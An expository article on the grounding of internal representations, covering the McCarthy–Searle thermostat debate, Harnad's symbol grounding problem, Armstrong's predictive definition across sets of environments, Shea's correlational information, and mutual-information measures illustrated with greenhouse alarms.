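# Grounding of internal representations in simple sensors, humans and artificial agents

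## The dispute over thermostats and the terms it needs

In philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence research, grounding is whatever connects a state inside a system to the thing it stands for, without relying on an outside interpreter. A person who thinks a room is cold has an internal state that is about the room. A thermostat in the room also has an internal state, which changes with the temperature. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the thermostat's state is about anything, and about what would make it so. Much of the disagreement goes back to an exchange between John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley.

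### McCarthy's three beliefs and Searle's reply

McCarthy (1979) wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs." His example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. He ascribed to it three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat was on or about its own beliefs. He also saw no need to say that it understood the concept "too cold". The structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to the language of the person describing the thermostat.

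McCarthy admitted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he made the claim partly to provoke. His reason for ascribing beliefs to machines in general was practical. An engineer with a program's complete listing may still be unable to observe its present state, or to simulate it fast enough to predict what it will do. Describing what the program believes and wants may then be the shortest way to express what the engineer knows. Ascribing beliefs helps a little even with thermostats, because their measuring mechanisms differ from one model to the next while the same three beliefs describe them all. When it was too hot upstairs in his own house, McCarthy asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve, but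 he had used the two suspected false beliefs to decide where to look.

McCarthy restricted when a machine should be said to have beliefs. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and change in a reasonable way, for example through observation. The machine's actions should make sense in light of its goals, and it should be given only as many beliefs as are needed to account for its behaviour. A stone does nothing, so it is given no beliefs. McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars, which are far more complex than thermostats.

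Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quoted McCarthy's sentence and asked readers to consider seriously, for one minute, what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Real beliefs, he wrote, have propositional content, meaning that a person believes that something is the case. They have conditions of satisfaction, which are the circumstances that would make them true. They have a direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. They can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. Searle concluded that the thermostat is not a candidate for having such beliefs.

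McCarthy could claim some of the items on this list for his thermostat. It has a minimal version of the technical features. "The room is too cold" is true in some circumstances and false in others, the reading is supposed to match the room, and the room is supposed to match the setting. But nothing in the device corresponds to nervousness or superstition. Searle would answer that even the technical features come from the people who describe and use the thermostat.

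Searle treated it as a starting fact for the study of the mind that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was not arguing for this claim at this point. His concern was that if thermostats have beliefs, so do telephones and light switches, and that if minds are everywhere, a science of the mind cannot explain how minds differ from livers.

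McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, called this a misunderstanding, since he had never held that all machines have beliefs. He thought belief was worth ascribing to a system only when that was the best way to express what someone knows about it, as it sometimes is with thermostats. For example, an adult can tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", and the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count empty sets and sets of one, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

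McCarthy has the stronger argument about light switches, because his criteria were stricter than Searle supposed. But another of Searle's objections still stands. He wanted the line between the mental and the non-mental to be intrinsic to the systems themselves, since otherwise any observer could count hurricanes as mental and people as non-mental. McCarthy's test depends on what some observer knows and finds useful to say. An engineer can use it to decide when to talk of beliefs, but it doesn't settle whether the thermostat would have any if no engineer existed.

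### Narrow and broad concepts of belief

Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher who later defined grounding as predictive success across a range of environments, considered and rejected the idea that Searle and McCarthy were using "belief" for two different things. On that view, the dispute disappears once we call Searle's kind "human-like beliefs" and McCarthy's kind "simplified beliefs".

Armstrong's argument starts from what happens when people extend a familiar concept to unfamiliar cases. Calling a person "good" usually implies that they are also loyal, considerate and truthful. A narrow extension of the concept to a machine keeps one feature, such as increasing total human welfare, and drops the other connotations. A broad extension keeps as many of them as possible. Armstrong asked whether one should leave an ageing relative in the care of a "good" machine. If the machine is good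 in the broad sense, the answer is yes, since it will behave roughly as a kind person would. If it is good only in the narrow sense, it might neglect or even kill the relative if that raised the welfare of everyone else. A broad extension is more likely to keep properties that nobody thought to write into the definition.

Armstrong read McCarthy's concept of belief as narrow. On this reading, a belief is something within the agent that varies with the truth of a proposition about the outside world, so connecting a part labelled "belief about temperature" to a thermometer is enough. Searle's concept is broad, and the thermostat doesn't meet it because it lacks most of what accompanies belief in humans. For Armstrong, the practical question behind the dispute was whether McCarthy's definition is sufficient for designing an agent that can reason as a human can. Neither man's definition mentions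 the ability to reason, and the broad concept is the better guide to properties that the definitions leave out. Armstrong did not think a reasoning machine would need anxious or superstitious beliefs, but he thought that some of the features that accompany human belief might be necessary, and that a machine with more of them was more likely to reason well. As evidence he pointed to the failure of symbolic AI, the research programme that tried to build intelligence out of explicitly written sentences and rules.

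This is only partly fair to McCarthy. Armstrong's summary of his concept leaves out the criteria about consistency, goals and sensible action. McCarthy also wrote in the same 1979 paper that programs able to reason about what they do not know would need beliefs about beliefs, which thermostats lack, so he was not offering the thermostat as a recipe. Symbolic AI could also have failed for reasons other than a thin notion of belief. And McCarthy preferred to take mental qualities one at a time for a reason. If a definition of mind includes most human qualities, McCarthy (1983) observed, existing machines have no minds, and the inquiry ends without using what people already know about beliefs and wants.

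Armstrong's point remains only as a warning that granting a thermostat a belief in McCarthy's sense implies nothing about what else the thermostat can do. This narrow concept is still the right one for finding the minimum a system needs for its states to be about something.

### Variables, environments and error

Asking how little is enough requires terms that do not assume an answer, as "believes" would. An internal variable, X, is a state inside a system that can take different values. Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and the amount of bend can serve as X. An external quantity, x, is a feature of the world outside the system that can take different values, such as room temperature.

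An environment is one set of circumstances in which the thermostat might operate, such as a winter evening with the windows shut, a morning with the sun on the casing, or an afternoon when a child is holding a candle. The environment set, E, is the range of environments over which someone assesses the match between X and x. If E contains only quiet winter evenings, the bend of the strip tracks the temperature of the room, meaning that it varies reliably with it. If E also includes the afternoons with the candle, the match is worse, even though the thermostat hasn't changed. It makes no sense to ask how well X tracks x without specifying E.

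Content is what a state is about, or what it presents as being the case, so that the state can be correct or incorrect. Misrepresentation occurs when a state's content is false or inaccurate on a given occasion. In McCarthy's example, a candle warms the thermostat's strip, which bends and turns off the furnace while the room is still cold. If the bend has the content "the room is too hot", the thermostat has misrepresented the room. If the bend has no content, the strip is just warm metal, and there is a mistake only from the point of view of whoever wanted a warm room.

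The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Smoke naturally means fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine does not, because there is no fire. Natural meaning therefore cannot be false. A shout of "Fire!" means that there is a fire whether or not there is one, and beliefs are like the shout in that they can be false. In the candle example, the bent strip naturally means that the strip is warm, but not that the room is. Anyone who wants to build content out of natural connections therefore has to explain how error is possible. One popular answer appeals to the strip's function, which it need not perform on every occasion.

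Two questions are easily confused here. The first is what makes a state a representation at all. An iron railing lengthens in warm weather and shortens in cold, and its length may track the air temperature quite well, but nobody thinks the railing has beliefs about the temperature. The second is what gives a representation its particular content. If the thermostat's strip does represent something, it could represent the temperature of the room, its own temperature, or the need for heat.

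McCarthy's own example raises the question of what a thermostat's states represent. Besides the version with three beliefs, he described one in which the thermostat has a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He could not say which version was better in general, but he would choose beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to consider errors in the thermometer. This is a sensible way for an engineer to choose a description, but it makes the content depend on the engineer's interests. Searle's verdict that the thermostat is not a candidate concerns only the separate question of whether it represents anything at all. A theory can do well on one question and badly on the other. The bare idea that a state represents whatever it varies with does badly on both, because it counts the railing as representing something and doesn't determine which of the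 many things the strip's bend varies with is the one it represents.

### Original content and the grounding of symbols

A thing's content is derived if it depends on the thing's users or designers, and original if it does not. The marks in a book have derived content because it comes from the people who write and read them. The number 20 printed on a thermostat's dial also has derived content, since the manufacturer could have printed anything there, but whether the same is true of the strip's bend is disputed.

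Searle held that a thermostat has no intentionality of its own. By intentionality he meant the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. He argued that people find it natural to say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature because tools are extensions of human purposes, but he considered this a metaphor. In his view, whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. McCarthy's approach did not need this distinction between a system's own intentionality and intentionality derived from people. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) said that he had never heard the phrase "derived intentionality" and asked who had coined it.

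Searle's main argument concerned computers. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching some Chinese symbols to others by their shapes. He knows no Chinese. If the rules are good enough, the symbols he passes out of the room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's answers, but he still does not understand a word. He concluded that a computer running the same program understands no more Chinese than he does.

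The psychologist Stevan Harnad drew from this a general problem about symbols. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens that a machine or a person combines according to explicit rules. The rules refer only to the tokens' shapes, but an interpreter can systematically assign meanings to the whole system. Harnad asked how those meanings could belong to the system itself rather than come from the interpreter. He gave the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads to further entries, and the search never reaches what any word means. The task is very hard even for someone who already speaks another language, though cryptologists have done something like it with ancient scripts, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought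 it impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and he considered this case the truer picture of a mind made only of symbols.

Defenders of the symbolic view usually replied that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad objected that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. His own proposal builds meaning from the senses upwards. The system first forms iconic representations, which are internal analogues of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. These let it judge how alike two inputs are, but not recognise a horse as a horse, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. To recognise a horse, it needs categorical representations. These are feature detectors, some innate and some learned, that pick out whatever reliably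 distinguishes members of a category from the things most easily confused with them. Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the features. The names of the categories are the elementary symbols, which the system can combine to describe new categories, such as defining a foal as a young horse.

Searle had already considered adding senses to a computer and thought it changed nothing. He imagined the computer inside a robot with a television camera, and then imagined himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, but he does not know this, and to him they are just more Chinese. The objection works best against a camera that delivers its output as arbitrary symbols. In Harnad's scheme the icons and features are not arbitrary, and their shapes constrain what the system does with the symbols built on them. This gives the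 word "horse" a connection to horses that no dictionary could supply. It does not yet explain why a detector's response to a mule on a dark night counts as an error about horses, since the detector could equally be described as detecting horses and badly lit mules.

Unlike a dictionary, a thermostat has contact with the world, but it has no symbols. Harnad noted that it can be described as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but that the rule is not explicitly represented anywhere inside it. On his account, it has at most a crude feature detector, with no name for the category it detects and nothing to combine such a name with. Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning, so his proposal does not settle whether a detector can have content when it has no symbols to ground.

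## Grounding as prediction across a set of environments

Armstrong (2018), in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, used the word "symbol" much more loosely than Harnad did. He called a variable X inside an agent a symbol for an external quantity x in a set of environments E if and only if "knowing X allows one to predict x well within E". X doesn't need an arbitrary shape or other symbols to combine with, so even the current in a thermostat's wire can be a symbol. He suggested measuring the quality of the prediction with information theory, for instance by how much learning X reduces uncertainty about x.

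Armstrong called this solution to the grounding problem "derisively simple". He thought that much of the earlier work was about how symbols might be grounded in theory, when it should have been about whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept. He also reinterpreted Searle's thermostat argument, taking the real problem to be that the thermostat's internal variables match the temperature poorly in general environments. Searle would not have accepted this, because his objection was that the thermostat has no intentionality of its own, and perfect accuracy would not have made it a better candidate for belief. Armstrong replaced Searle's question with one that people can settle by experiment, but this is an improvement only if the new question captures what they were disagreeing about.

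### Why the environments are part of the definition

Someone who claims that X is a symbol for x will nearly always have an example in which X gets x right, while someone who denies it will often produce another environment in which X goes wrong and conclude that the agent never really understood x. Armstrong put E into the definition because of this pattern. Both sides can be right about their own examples, and they stop contradicting each other once each states which environments the claim covers. With the thermostat, one side is thinking of the quiet winter evenings and the other of the afternoons with the candle. The pattern also suggested to Armstrong that people usually show that an agent lacks understanding by pointing to its errors, which can be observed.

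The definition is still ambiguous, because X might predict x well on average over E or well in every environment in E. X can do well on average and still fail badly in some environments. Suppose a burglar enters a building through a window on one night of the year, and the alarm on the door stays silent all year. The alarm was right on 364 nights out of 365, but it missed the only intrusion. We therefore have to specify how much each environment counts when we say that X predicts x "well".

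Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as a matter of degree, which an auditor assesses relative to four items that should be declared in advance: the context, the type of meaning, the threat model (the disturbances that the system should withstand) and the reference distribution (the population of situations against which the auditor judges the system). Their example is a robot that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". The context is one particular kitchen, and the type of meaning is reference to objects in the world. The threats include misheard words, changes of lighting and partly hidden objects, and the reference distribution is a pool of kitchens unfamiliar to the robot. A single accuracy score describes the robot's performance under only one such set of choices.

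In the thermostat example, the winter evenings would be part of the reference distribution, and the child with the candle would be part of the threat model. Armstrong's set of environments, E, combines the two. This is fine as long as anyone using the definition specifies how often the candle appears.

### Four variables for temperature

Armstrong applied the definition to a thermostat, a human, and an idealised superintelligent robot that is highly motivated to record the correct temperature. The external quantity is the average temperature around the agent. The thermostat's internal variable is the current that reaches it along a wire from a thermometer. The robot's internal variable measures temperature. The human has two internal variables, the feeling "this feels hot here" and the estimate the human makes when determined to report the right figure and able to use thermometers and similar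 tools.

The feeling predicts temperature poorly almost everywhere. It is coarse, and a fever, a chill, anger (which raises body temperature) or a walk from a hot place into a cold one can distort it. By Armstrong's definition, it is therefore the weakest candidate for a symbol of temperature. He included it because the concept of temperature grew out of it. People first identified heat by how things felt in typical circumstances. The physical quantity is a narrow, rigorously defined extension of that idea, and it turned out not to match the original feeling very well.

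He then widened the set of environments in stages. Under laboratory conditions, the thermostat's current, the careful human estimate and the robot's variable all match the temperature. Across all typical environments, the human and the robot still do well, though the robot is probably more precise, but the thermostat begins to fail. If the sun falls on its thermometer, the reading is too high, whereas a person in charge of the same thermometer could move it into the shade. If somebody connects a different wire, the current may have nothing to do with the room.

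In the next set, a rather dim adversary tries to fool all three. The human and the robot protect their measurements, but the thermostat cannot. Armstrong then introduced an adversary who is very intelligent but not superintelligent. He expected the human's estimate to stop tracking the temperature and the robot to detect the tricks. The robot's success is unsurprising, since he chose an adversary less capable than the robot. In the set of all environments, even the robot fails in some, because no computable agent can predict well in every one.

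Armstrong answered "Perhaps" to the question of whether the human's failure against the clever adversary shows that people don't really understand temperature. The deceived person plainly fails to understand something, if only what the adversary is doing. But the person could correct the estimate given the right information, whereas no information would make the thermostat behave correctly. This contrast seems right, but the definition doesn't include it, because it covers only how well X predicts x and not what the agent would do if told more. One could include it by adding environments to E in which a trustworthy bystander explains the trick. The human would do better in those environments, but the thermostat would not. This remedy is limited, as Armstrong acknowledged, because a sufficiently intelligent adversary would use tricks that no human could follow even with an explanation.

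It also seems odd to treat every failure as a lack of understanding. If a host tricks a guest into thinking a warm room is cold, most people would say that the guest has a false belief about the temperature. Under Armstrong's definition, this can count as an error if the deception is rare in a set of environments E where the guest's estimates are otherwise good. If E contains only such deceptions, the guest's estimate is no longer a symbol for temperature in E, and it is hard to see what the estimate would be wrong about.

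### Five ways of watching a greenhouse

In March 2019 Armstrong replaced the temperature example because he wanted a quantity that humans track well, and people do not sense temperature finely. The new external quantity is whether any human is in a certain greenhouse, which starts empty. Five agents watch for intruders, and each has an internal variable that is supposed to match this quantity.

The simplest is a door alarm, which goes off when opening the door breaks a circuit. It will catch a passer-by who wanders in or a naive burglar, but an intruder can avoid it by climbing through a window. The wind, an earthquake or someone who opens the door and stays outside will set it off when the greenhouse is empty. Its variable tracks the state of its circuit much better than it tracks the presence of people.

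The next example is a camera that detects heat and raises the alarm when something of roughly human size and temperature is inside. It can detect an intruder who comes in through a window, but not one who first sprays the lens with paint that blocks infrared light. A bear might also set it off by mistake. Armstrong thought the camera clearly worked in a much wider set of environments than the door alarm.

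The third watcher is a human guard who looks into the greenhouse from time to time. People are very good at noticing other people, so it is hard to make a moderately attentive guard miss an intruder or believe in one who isn't there. Armstrong thought the second would probably be easier. An intelligent adversary might still confuse or overwhelm the guard. The fourth watcher is a person with a great deal of time and money who only tries to detect intrusions and can add alarms, cameras and even crowds of onlookers. The fifth is a superintelligent robot version of that person.

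According to Armstrong, each watcher on this list works in a much larger set of environments than the one before, but no set entirely contains the previous one. If an intruder paints over the camera's lens and then walks in through the door, the door alarm goes off but the camera misses the intruder. Someone disguised as a table might fool the guard but still show up on the camera. A manipulation that exploits the wealthy watcher's personality might fail on the guard. In some extremely complicated environments, the robot is wrong and the other four are right.

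Without nesting, we need another way to compare the sizes of the sets. Armstrong suggested giving each environment a probability based on how short a computer program could describe it, so that simple environments count for more than contrived ones, and then updating these probabilities on the assumption that the world is roughly as we believe it to be. He said he would bet that the total probability of the environments in which a watcher does well increases along the list, from the door alarm to the robot.

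Nobody has done this calculation, and the result would depend on the programming language and on how close a match must be to count. The wager is plausible for the guard and the door alarm, since there are so many everyday ways to open a door without entering. It is less secure for the camera and the door alarm at any particular site, because the ordering concerns all environments weighted together. If the greenhouse is in bear country and has bars on its windows, for example, the door alarm may be more reliable than the camera.

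### When the external quantity is ill defined

A mismatch between X and x can be due to a fault in x, not only a fault in X as assumed so far. Armstrong gave three examples, in which x is whether an object is natural, whether a human is good, and whether an agent of any kind is good.

Armstrong thought that "natural" has no definite sense outside very narrow sets of environments. If people give conflicting answers about whether some strange new object is natural, they have not misunderstood anything, because there is no correct answer. "This human is good" is far more complicated than temperature, but it is well defined over a large class of environments. As long as "human" means something close to present-day people, the features that go with goodness, such as kindness, consideration and loyalty, tend to occur together, and one can classify a person by whether they have most of them. So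 when a clever adversary misleads people about who is good, Armstrong was inclined to say that those people lack an understanding of "good" in those circumstances. "This agent is good" is clear enough when the agent is human. For other agents, a judgement has nothing definite to match until someone chooses between a narrow and a broad extension of the word.

He advised checking that x is unambiguous in an unusual environment before claiming that an agent fails to understand x there. Even the two main examples can be ambiguous. The average temperature around an agent depends on how far "around" extends, which matters in a room with a stove at one end and an open window at the other. A person leaning through the greenhouse window with both feet on the grass is neither clearly inside nor clearly outside, so a guard who hesitates has not made a mistake.

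Someone who wants to defend a favourite detector could abuse this advice by declaring x ill defined in exactly those environments where the detector fails. To prevent this, one has to decide whether x is well defined without looking at how X performs. The candle case passes this check easily, since the room has a definite temperature whatever the child is doing, and the thermostat's reading is wrong.

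### Shea's regions

Philosophers who build content out of correlations have faced the same need to say where a correlation holds. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gave the requirement a precise form. Let a be an item that can be in state F, such as a thermostat's strip that bends past a certain point, and let b be an item that can be in state G, such as a room that is warmer than 20 degrees. Write P(Gb) for the probability that b is in G, and P(Gb|Fa) for that probability given that a is in F. Then a's being in F carries what Shea calls exploitable correlational information about b's being in G if and only if one can pick a region D for a and a region D′ for b in which a single explanation makes this inequality hold throughout:

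P(Gb|Fa) > P(Gb).

The definition also allows the opposite case, in which the probability is lower throughout the regions. A region is usually a stretch of space and time, but it can be any collection, such as one person's adolescence. The requirement of a single explanation, or "univocal reason" in Shea's words, rules out coincidences. Shea imagined a shade of green that, on meat, is a sign of a harmful bacterium. A person who has fallen ill from green meat might start avoiding leaves of the same colour. If the colour in leaves happens to indicate a toxin that the plants produce against herbivores, the person avoids the toxin only by luck, because it has nothing to do with the bacterium.

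Armstrong's definition has no such condition. Suppose two houses have the same model of thermostat. The first thermostat responds to the air in the room. The second has a glass cover that keeps the air out but lets in sunshine, which may also heat the room. If it does, both readings may predict room temperature well. Under Armstrong's definition, both houses can belong to a single E, and both can count as successes. For Shea there are two correlations with separate explanations, and someone who learned to trust the first thermostat would be right about the second only by accident. Shea's condition is an improvement because it gives a reason to expect a correlation to continue in cases that nobody has checked. In other respects Shea's definition is less demanding. X only has to change the probability of x, whereas Armstrong required X to predict x well. Shea let the required strength depend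 on the case. For example, even a very weak sign of a predator may be worth heeding, because ignoring a real predator could be fatal.

Some correlation will hold in many regions, and Shea did not single out one of them in the definition. Which region matters depends on the system's circumstances. If the aim is to explain how a pattern of behaviour became established, whether through evolution, learning or helping the organism to survive, the correlation must be strong enough in the region where that happened. If the aim is to predict whether the behaviour will succeed in future, the relevant region is the one where the system will operate.

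This limits what an exotic counterexample can show. The guard learned to recognise people from ordinary examples, who were rarely disguised as tables. On Shea's approach, a disguised intruder lies outside the region that explains the guard's ability, so failing to recognise one does not show that the guard's judgements were never about people. Armstrong's critic may put anything into E. But a greenhouse owner deciding whether to rely on the guard next winter cares little about how the guard learned to recognise people. If burglars have started disguising themselves as tables, the owner needs an E that includes them.

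### One agent judging another's symbols

Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, considered grounding from the perspective of someone who wants to use another agent's symbols. He imagined a detailed encyclopaedia of the world in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read, and a short text in both Linear A and English that, like the Rosetta Stone, is enough to translate the language. The encyclopaedia contains far more information than the short text but is nearly useless without it. With the short text, the encyclopaedia becomes a full account of the world, even though the quantity of information on its pages, in the technical sense, has not changed.

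He explained that the encyclopaedia's writer had symbols that were already connected to the world, as does the English reader, so the bilingual text only has to translate between the two sets of symbols. He contrasted this with a randomly generated book of the same length and information content. One could perhaps invent a key that turned the random book into truths about the world, but the key would have to be enormous because it would have to contain all the facts. The encyclopaedia, unlike the random book, is therefore at least potentially grounded for the reader, because a short translation exists.

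A short bilingual text cannot contain every word, so the reader must work out the rest from patterns within the encyclopaedia. In Armstrong's example, a reader suspects that "snark" means fur, and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. The rabbit is the better guess if the writer nearly always expects snark where there is gavagai, and the meal is the better guess if the writer never does. This somewhat weakens Harnad's point about the Chinese dictionary, because the writer formed the relations among the words by dealing with the world, which makes those relations evidence about what the words mean. But the example works only because the reader already has some idea what "snark" might mean.

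In the same essay, Armstrong dropped the assumption that x is a feature of the world itself. An agent can use the idea of a human being even though nobody can define a human being unambiguously in terms of physics. Translation only requires that another agent understand roughly what the first one means. He therefore replaced x with a feature in the second agent's model.

Call the agent with the symbol A and the agent who is judging it B. B cannot look directly at what A's symbol is doing, so B considers various hypotheses about what A has observed, how A connects observations to symbols and how A's symbols relate to each other. B weights each hypothesis by its probability and arrives at an estimate of the symbol's value. Let a be the value of A's symbol as B models it, b the value of some feature in B's own model, and h everything that B has observed so far. In simplified notation, B considers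 A's symbol perfectly grounded if there is a feature b such that, for every possible history h and every value n,

P_B(a = n | h) = P_B(b = n | h),

where P_B is the probability that B assigns. Whatever B has seen, B must expect A's symbol to have a given value exactly as strongly as B expects the feature itself to have it.

Armstrong immediately called this far too strong. In his example, the feature is the number of people in a room. When A is in the room and B is outside, B doesn't know the number but trusts A to know it, so the two sides of the equation agree. When B is in the room and A is outside, B sees four people and is certain of the number but quite uncertain about A's estimate, so the equation fails. It would hold in every situation only if B thought that A always knew at least as much as B did, which is hardly ever true of two agents who see different things.

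B has to work out when to rely on A. B may know, for example, that a convincing humanlike robot in a badly lit room might lead A to count one person too many. Armstrong compared this task to the ordinary human skill of judging what other people know. He therefore replaced the question of whether A's symbols are grounded with the question of what they are grounded as, and in which contexts, because a yes or no answer would not tell B when to rely on A.

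### Whether this makes grounding depend on an observer

Grounding was meant to remove the need for an outside interpreter, and B looks very much like one. Harnad's standard, from *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993), is that the connection between symbols and their objects must not depend exclusively on an interpretation by someone outside the system. He imagined a robot with all the verbal and physical abilities of a person. It would still pick out cats when it used its symbol CAT, whether or not anyone else took the symbol to mean cats. He did not think even this would prove that the symbol meant anything to the robot.

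Armstrong's 2018 definition meets the standard reasonably well. People choose x, E and how good a prediction has to be, but after that the result doesn't depend on them. Similarly, someone who asks whether a bridge will carry ten tonnes in January chooses the load and the month, but not whether the bridge holds. The thermostat's current would still match the temperature on quiet evenings if nobody ever looked at it.

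People also choose X, which is more troublesome. One reader of the 2018 essay objected that Armstrong, by starting from variables, had assumed the gap between symbols and meanings was already bridged. The reader's reason was that a person understands cups by using them long before having a word for them. Another complained that Armstrong had taken for granted an ontology, a stock of things and properties to reason about. Armstrong himself had said that he was treating the variables as given, and that finding them inside an agent from its algorithm alone was a further problem.

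The 2020 version does much worse by Harnad's standard. As Armstrong pointed out, it rests entirely on B's estimate of A's symbols, so B could be wrong about everything inside A and still find A's symbols perfectly grounded. In his example, A feels fear and disgust together when it is cold and at no other time. B might treat "fear plus disgust" as a single symbol for cold and use it to predict the temperature correctly, although A has no such symbol.

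This case is fairly harmless because, although B made up the grouping, A's fear and disgust do coincide with the cold. A worse case is a householder who believes, whatever happens, that the thermostat's reading equals the room's temperature. This householder meets the condition for perfect grounding even if the needle has been stuck for years, because the condition depends only on what the householder believes.

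Treating B's judgement as a fallible estimate of the match that the 2018 definition describes resolves this problem. Armstrong's own account requires this, because he described B's task as an empirical assessment of another agent's knowledge, honesty and accuracy, and there would be nothing to assess if B's opinion settled the matter. Some cases still leave room for judgement. In a later essay, Armstrong considered a meteorologist who hears a lie about the temperature from someone they respect and changes a correct estimate to a wrong one. This can be called a failure to understand temperature or an ordinary mistake about whom to trust, and Armstrong left the choice to whoever is judging.

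Even under the 2018 definition, though, anyone may be the one predicting x from X, and the agent itself need not use X. A neighbour could predict the weather from the length of an iron railing. Quigley and Maynard try to exclude meanings that an outside analyst has supplied. Their weaker requirement is that the mechanisms connecting symbols to meanings operate inside the agent. The stronger version also requires the agent to have acquired those mechanisms through its own learning or through evolution. A thermostat could meet the weaker requirement because its mechanism is inside the casing, but it fails the stronger one because a manufacturer put the mechanism there.

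Shea answers the worry differently. He holds that a correlation contributes to content when it helps to explain causally how the system manages to do what it does. The railing's length doesn't explain anything the railing does, even if the neighbour can forecast well from it. Shea assumes, without trying to prove it, that such explanations hold whether or not anyone is interested in giving them. He concedes that if this is wrong, content depends on people's interests too, but then so do the causal explanations of every other science.

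## Measures of correspondence

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong suggested measuring how well X predicts x by looking for high mutual information between the two, or low conditional entropy of x given X. Both quantities are defined in terms of entropy and come from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication systems.

### From entropy to mutual information

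The entropy of x, written H(x), is the uncertainty about x before anyone looks at X. If P(x) is the probability of each value of x, then

H(x) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over all the values that x can take. The unit is the bit. If an intruder is in the greenhouse on half of all nights, the entropy is 1 bit. Four equally likely room temperatures have an entropy of 2 bits, and a quantity that never changes has an entropy of 0.

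Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about x that remains after someone has learned X. To calculate it, one works out the entropy of x separately for each value of X, and then averages the results according to how often X takes each value:

H(x|X) = −Σ P(X) Σ P(x|X) log₂ P(x|X).

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;x) = H(x) − H(x|X).

The mutual information between X and x is zero when they are independent and never exceeds H(x). It is also symmetric, so an alarm carries as much information about the presence of intruders as their presence carries about the alarm.

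Armstrong's two suggestions can give conflicting results, as they do for the silent door alarm in the building with one burglary a year. The entropy of x is only about 0.027 bits a night, because a burglary is so unlikely. The silent alarm doesn't reduce it, so the conditional entropy is equally low and the mutual information is zero. The low conditional entropy and low error rate make the alarm look excellent, but the mutual information correctly shows that an alarm that never changes is no use for predicting anything. Even a flawless alarm in that building would score only 0.027 bits a night, however, and the score ignores how much a missed burglary costs. Dividing the mutual information by H(x) gives the share of the uncertainty that the alarm removes, which is fairer for comparing buildings but still ignores the cost.

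The correlation coefficient, another common measure, shows how closely the relationship between two quantities fits a straight line. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at 18, 19, 21 or 22 degrees, and a sensor reports only how far the temperature is from 20. Its readings are 2, 1, 1 and 2, respectively. The correlation between reading and temperature is zero, because the reading is as likely to be high in a cold room as in a warm one. Yet the reading narrows four possible temperatures to two, so it removes 1 of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature.

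### One alarm in three environments

Suppose now that an intruder is present on half of all nights, and that an alarm either rings or stays silent. It makes mistakes equally often in both directions, ringing at an empty greenhouse as often as it misses a person. If e is the error rate, the mutual information is

I(X;x) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

On calm nights the alarm is never wrong and carries 1 bit of information. On windy nights it is wrong 10% of the time and carries 0.531 bits, so a fairly small error rate removes nearly half of the information. In storms it is wrong half the time and carries 0 bits, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. The average over the three kinds of night is 0.510 bits.

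Mixing the three kinds of night in equal numbers gives an overall error rate of 20%, which corresponds to only 0.278 bits. The alarm and the nights are the same, but the person reading the alarm no longer knows the weather. Someone who knew the weather could be certain after a ring on a calm night and would learn nothing from a ring in a storm, but without that knowledge every ring justifies the same 80% confidence.

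The gap between the information within each environment and the information over the pooled environments can span the whole scale. For example, an alarm might work perfectly in half of the environments and have swapped wires in the other half, where it rings when the greenhouse is empty and falls silent when a person enters. Within each environment it carries 1 bit, because anyone who knows how it is wired can tell whether a person is there. Over the pooled environments it carries 0 bits, because a ring is equally likely with and without a person.

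Pooling can also overstate how much information a device carries. Suppose one greenhouse is always occupied and its alarm is stuck on, while another is always empty and its alarm is stuck off. Neither alarm carries any information about whether its own greenhouse is occupied. If equal numbers of readings from the two are pooled, the signal carries 1 bit about occupancy, but only because it reveals which greenhouse the reading came from.

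| Alarm | Average within environments | Pooled | Worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs in 0%, 10% and 50% of cases | 0.510 bits | 0.278 bits | 0 bits |
| Perfect, but reversed in half of the environments | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Jammed on where occupied, off where empty | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

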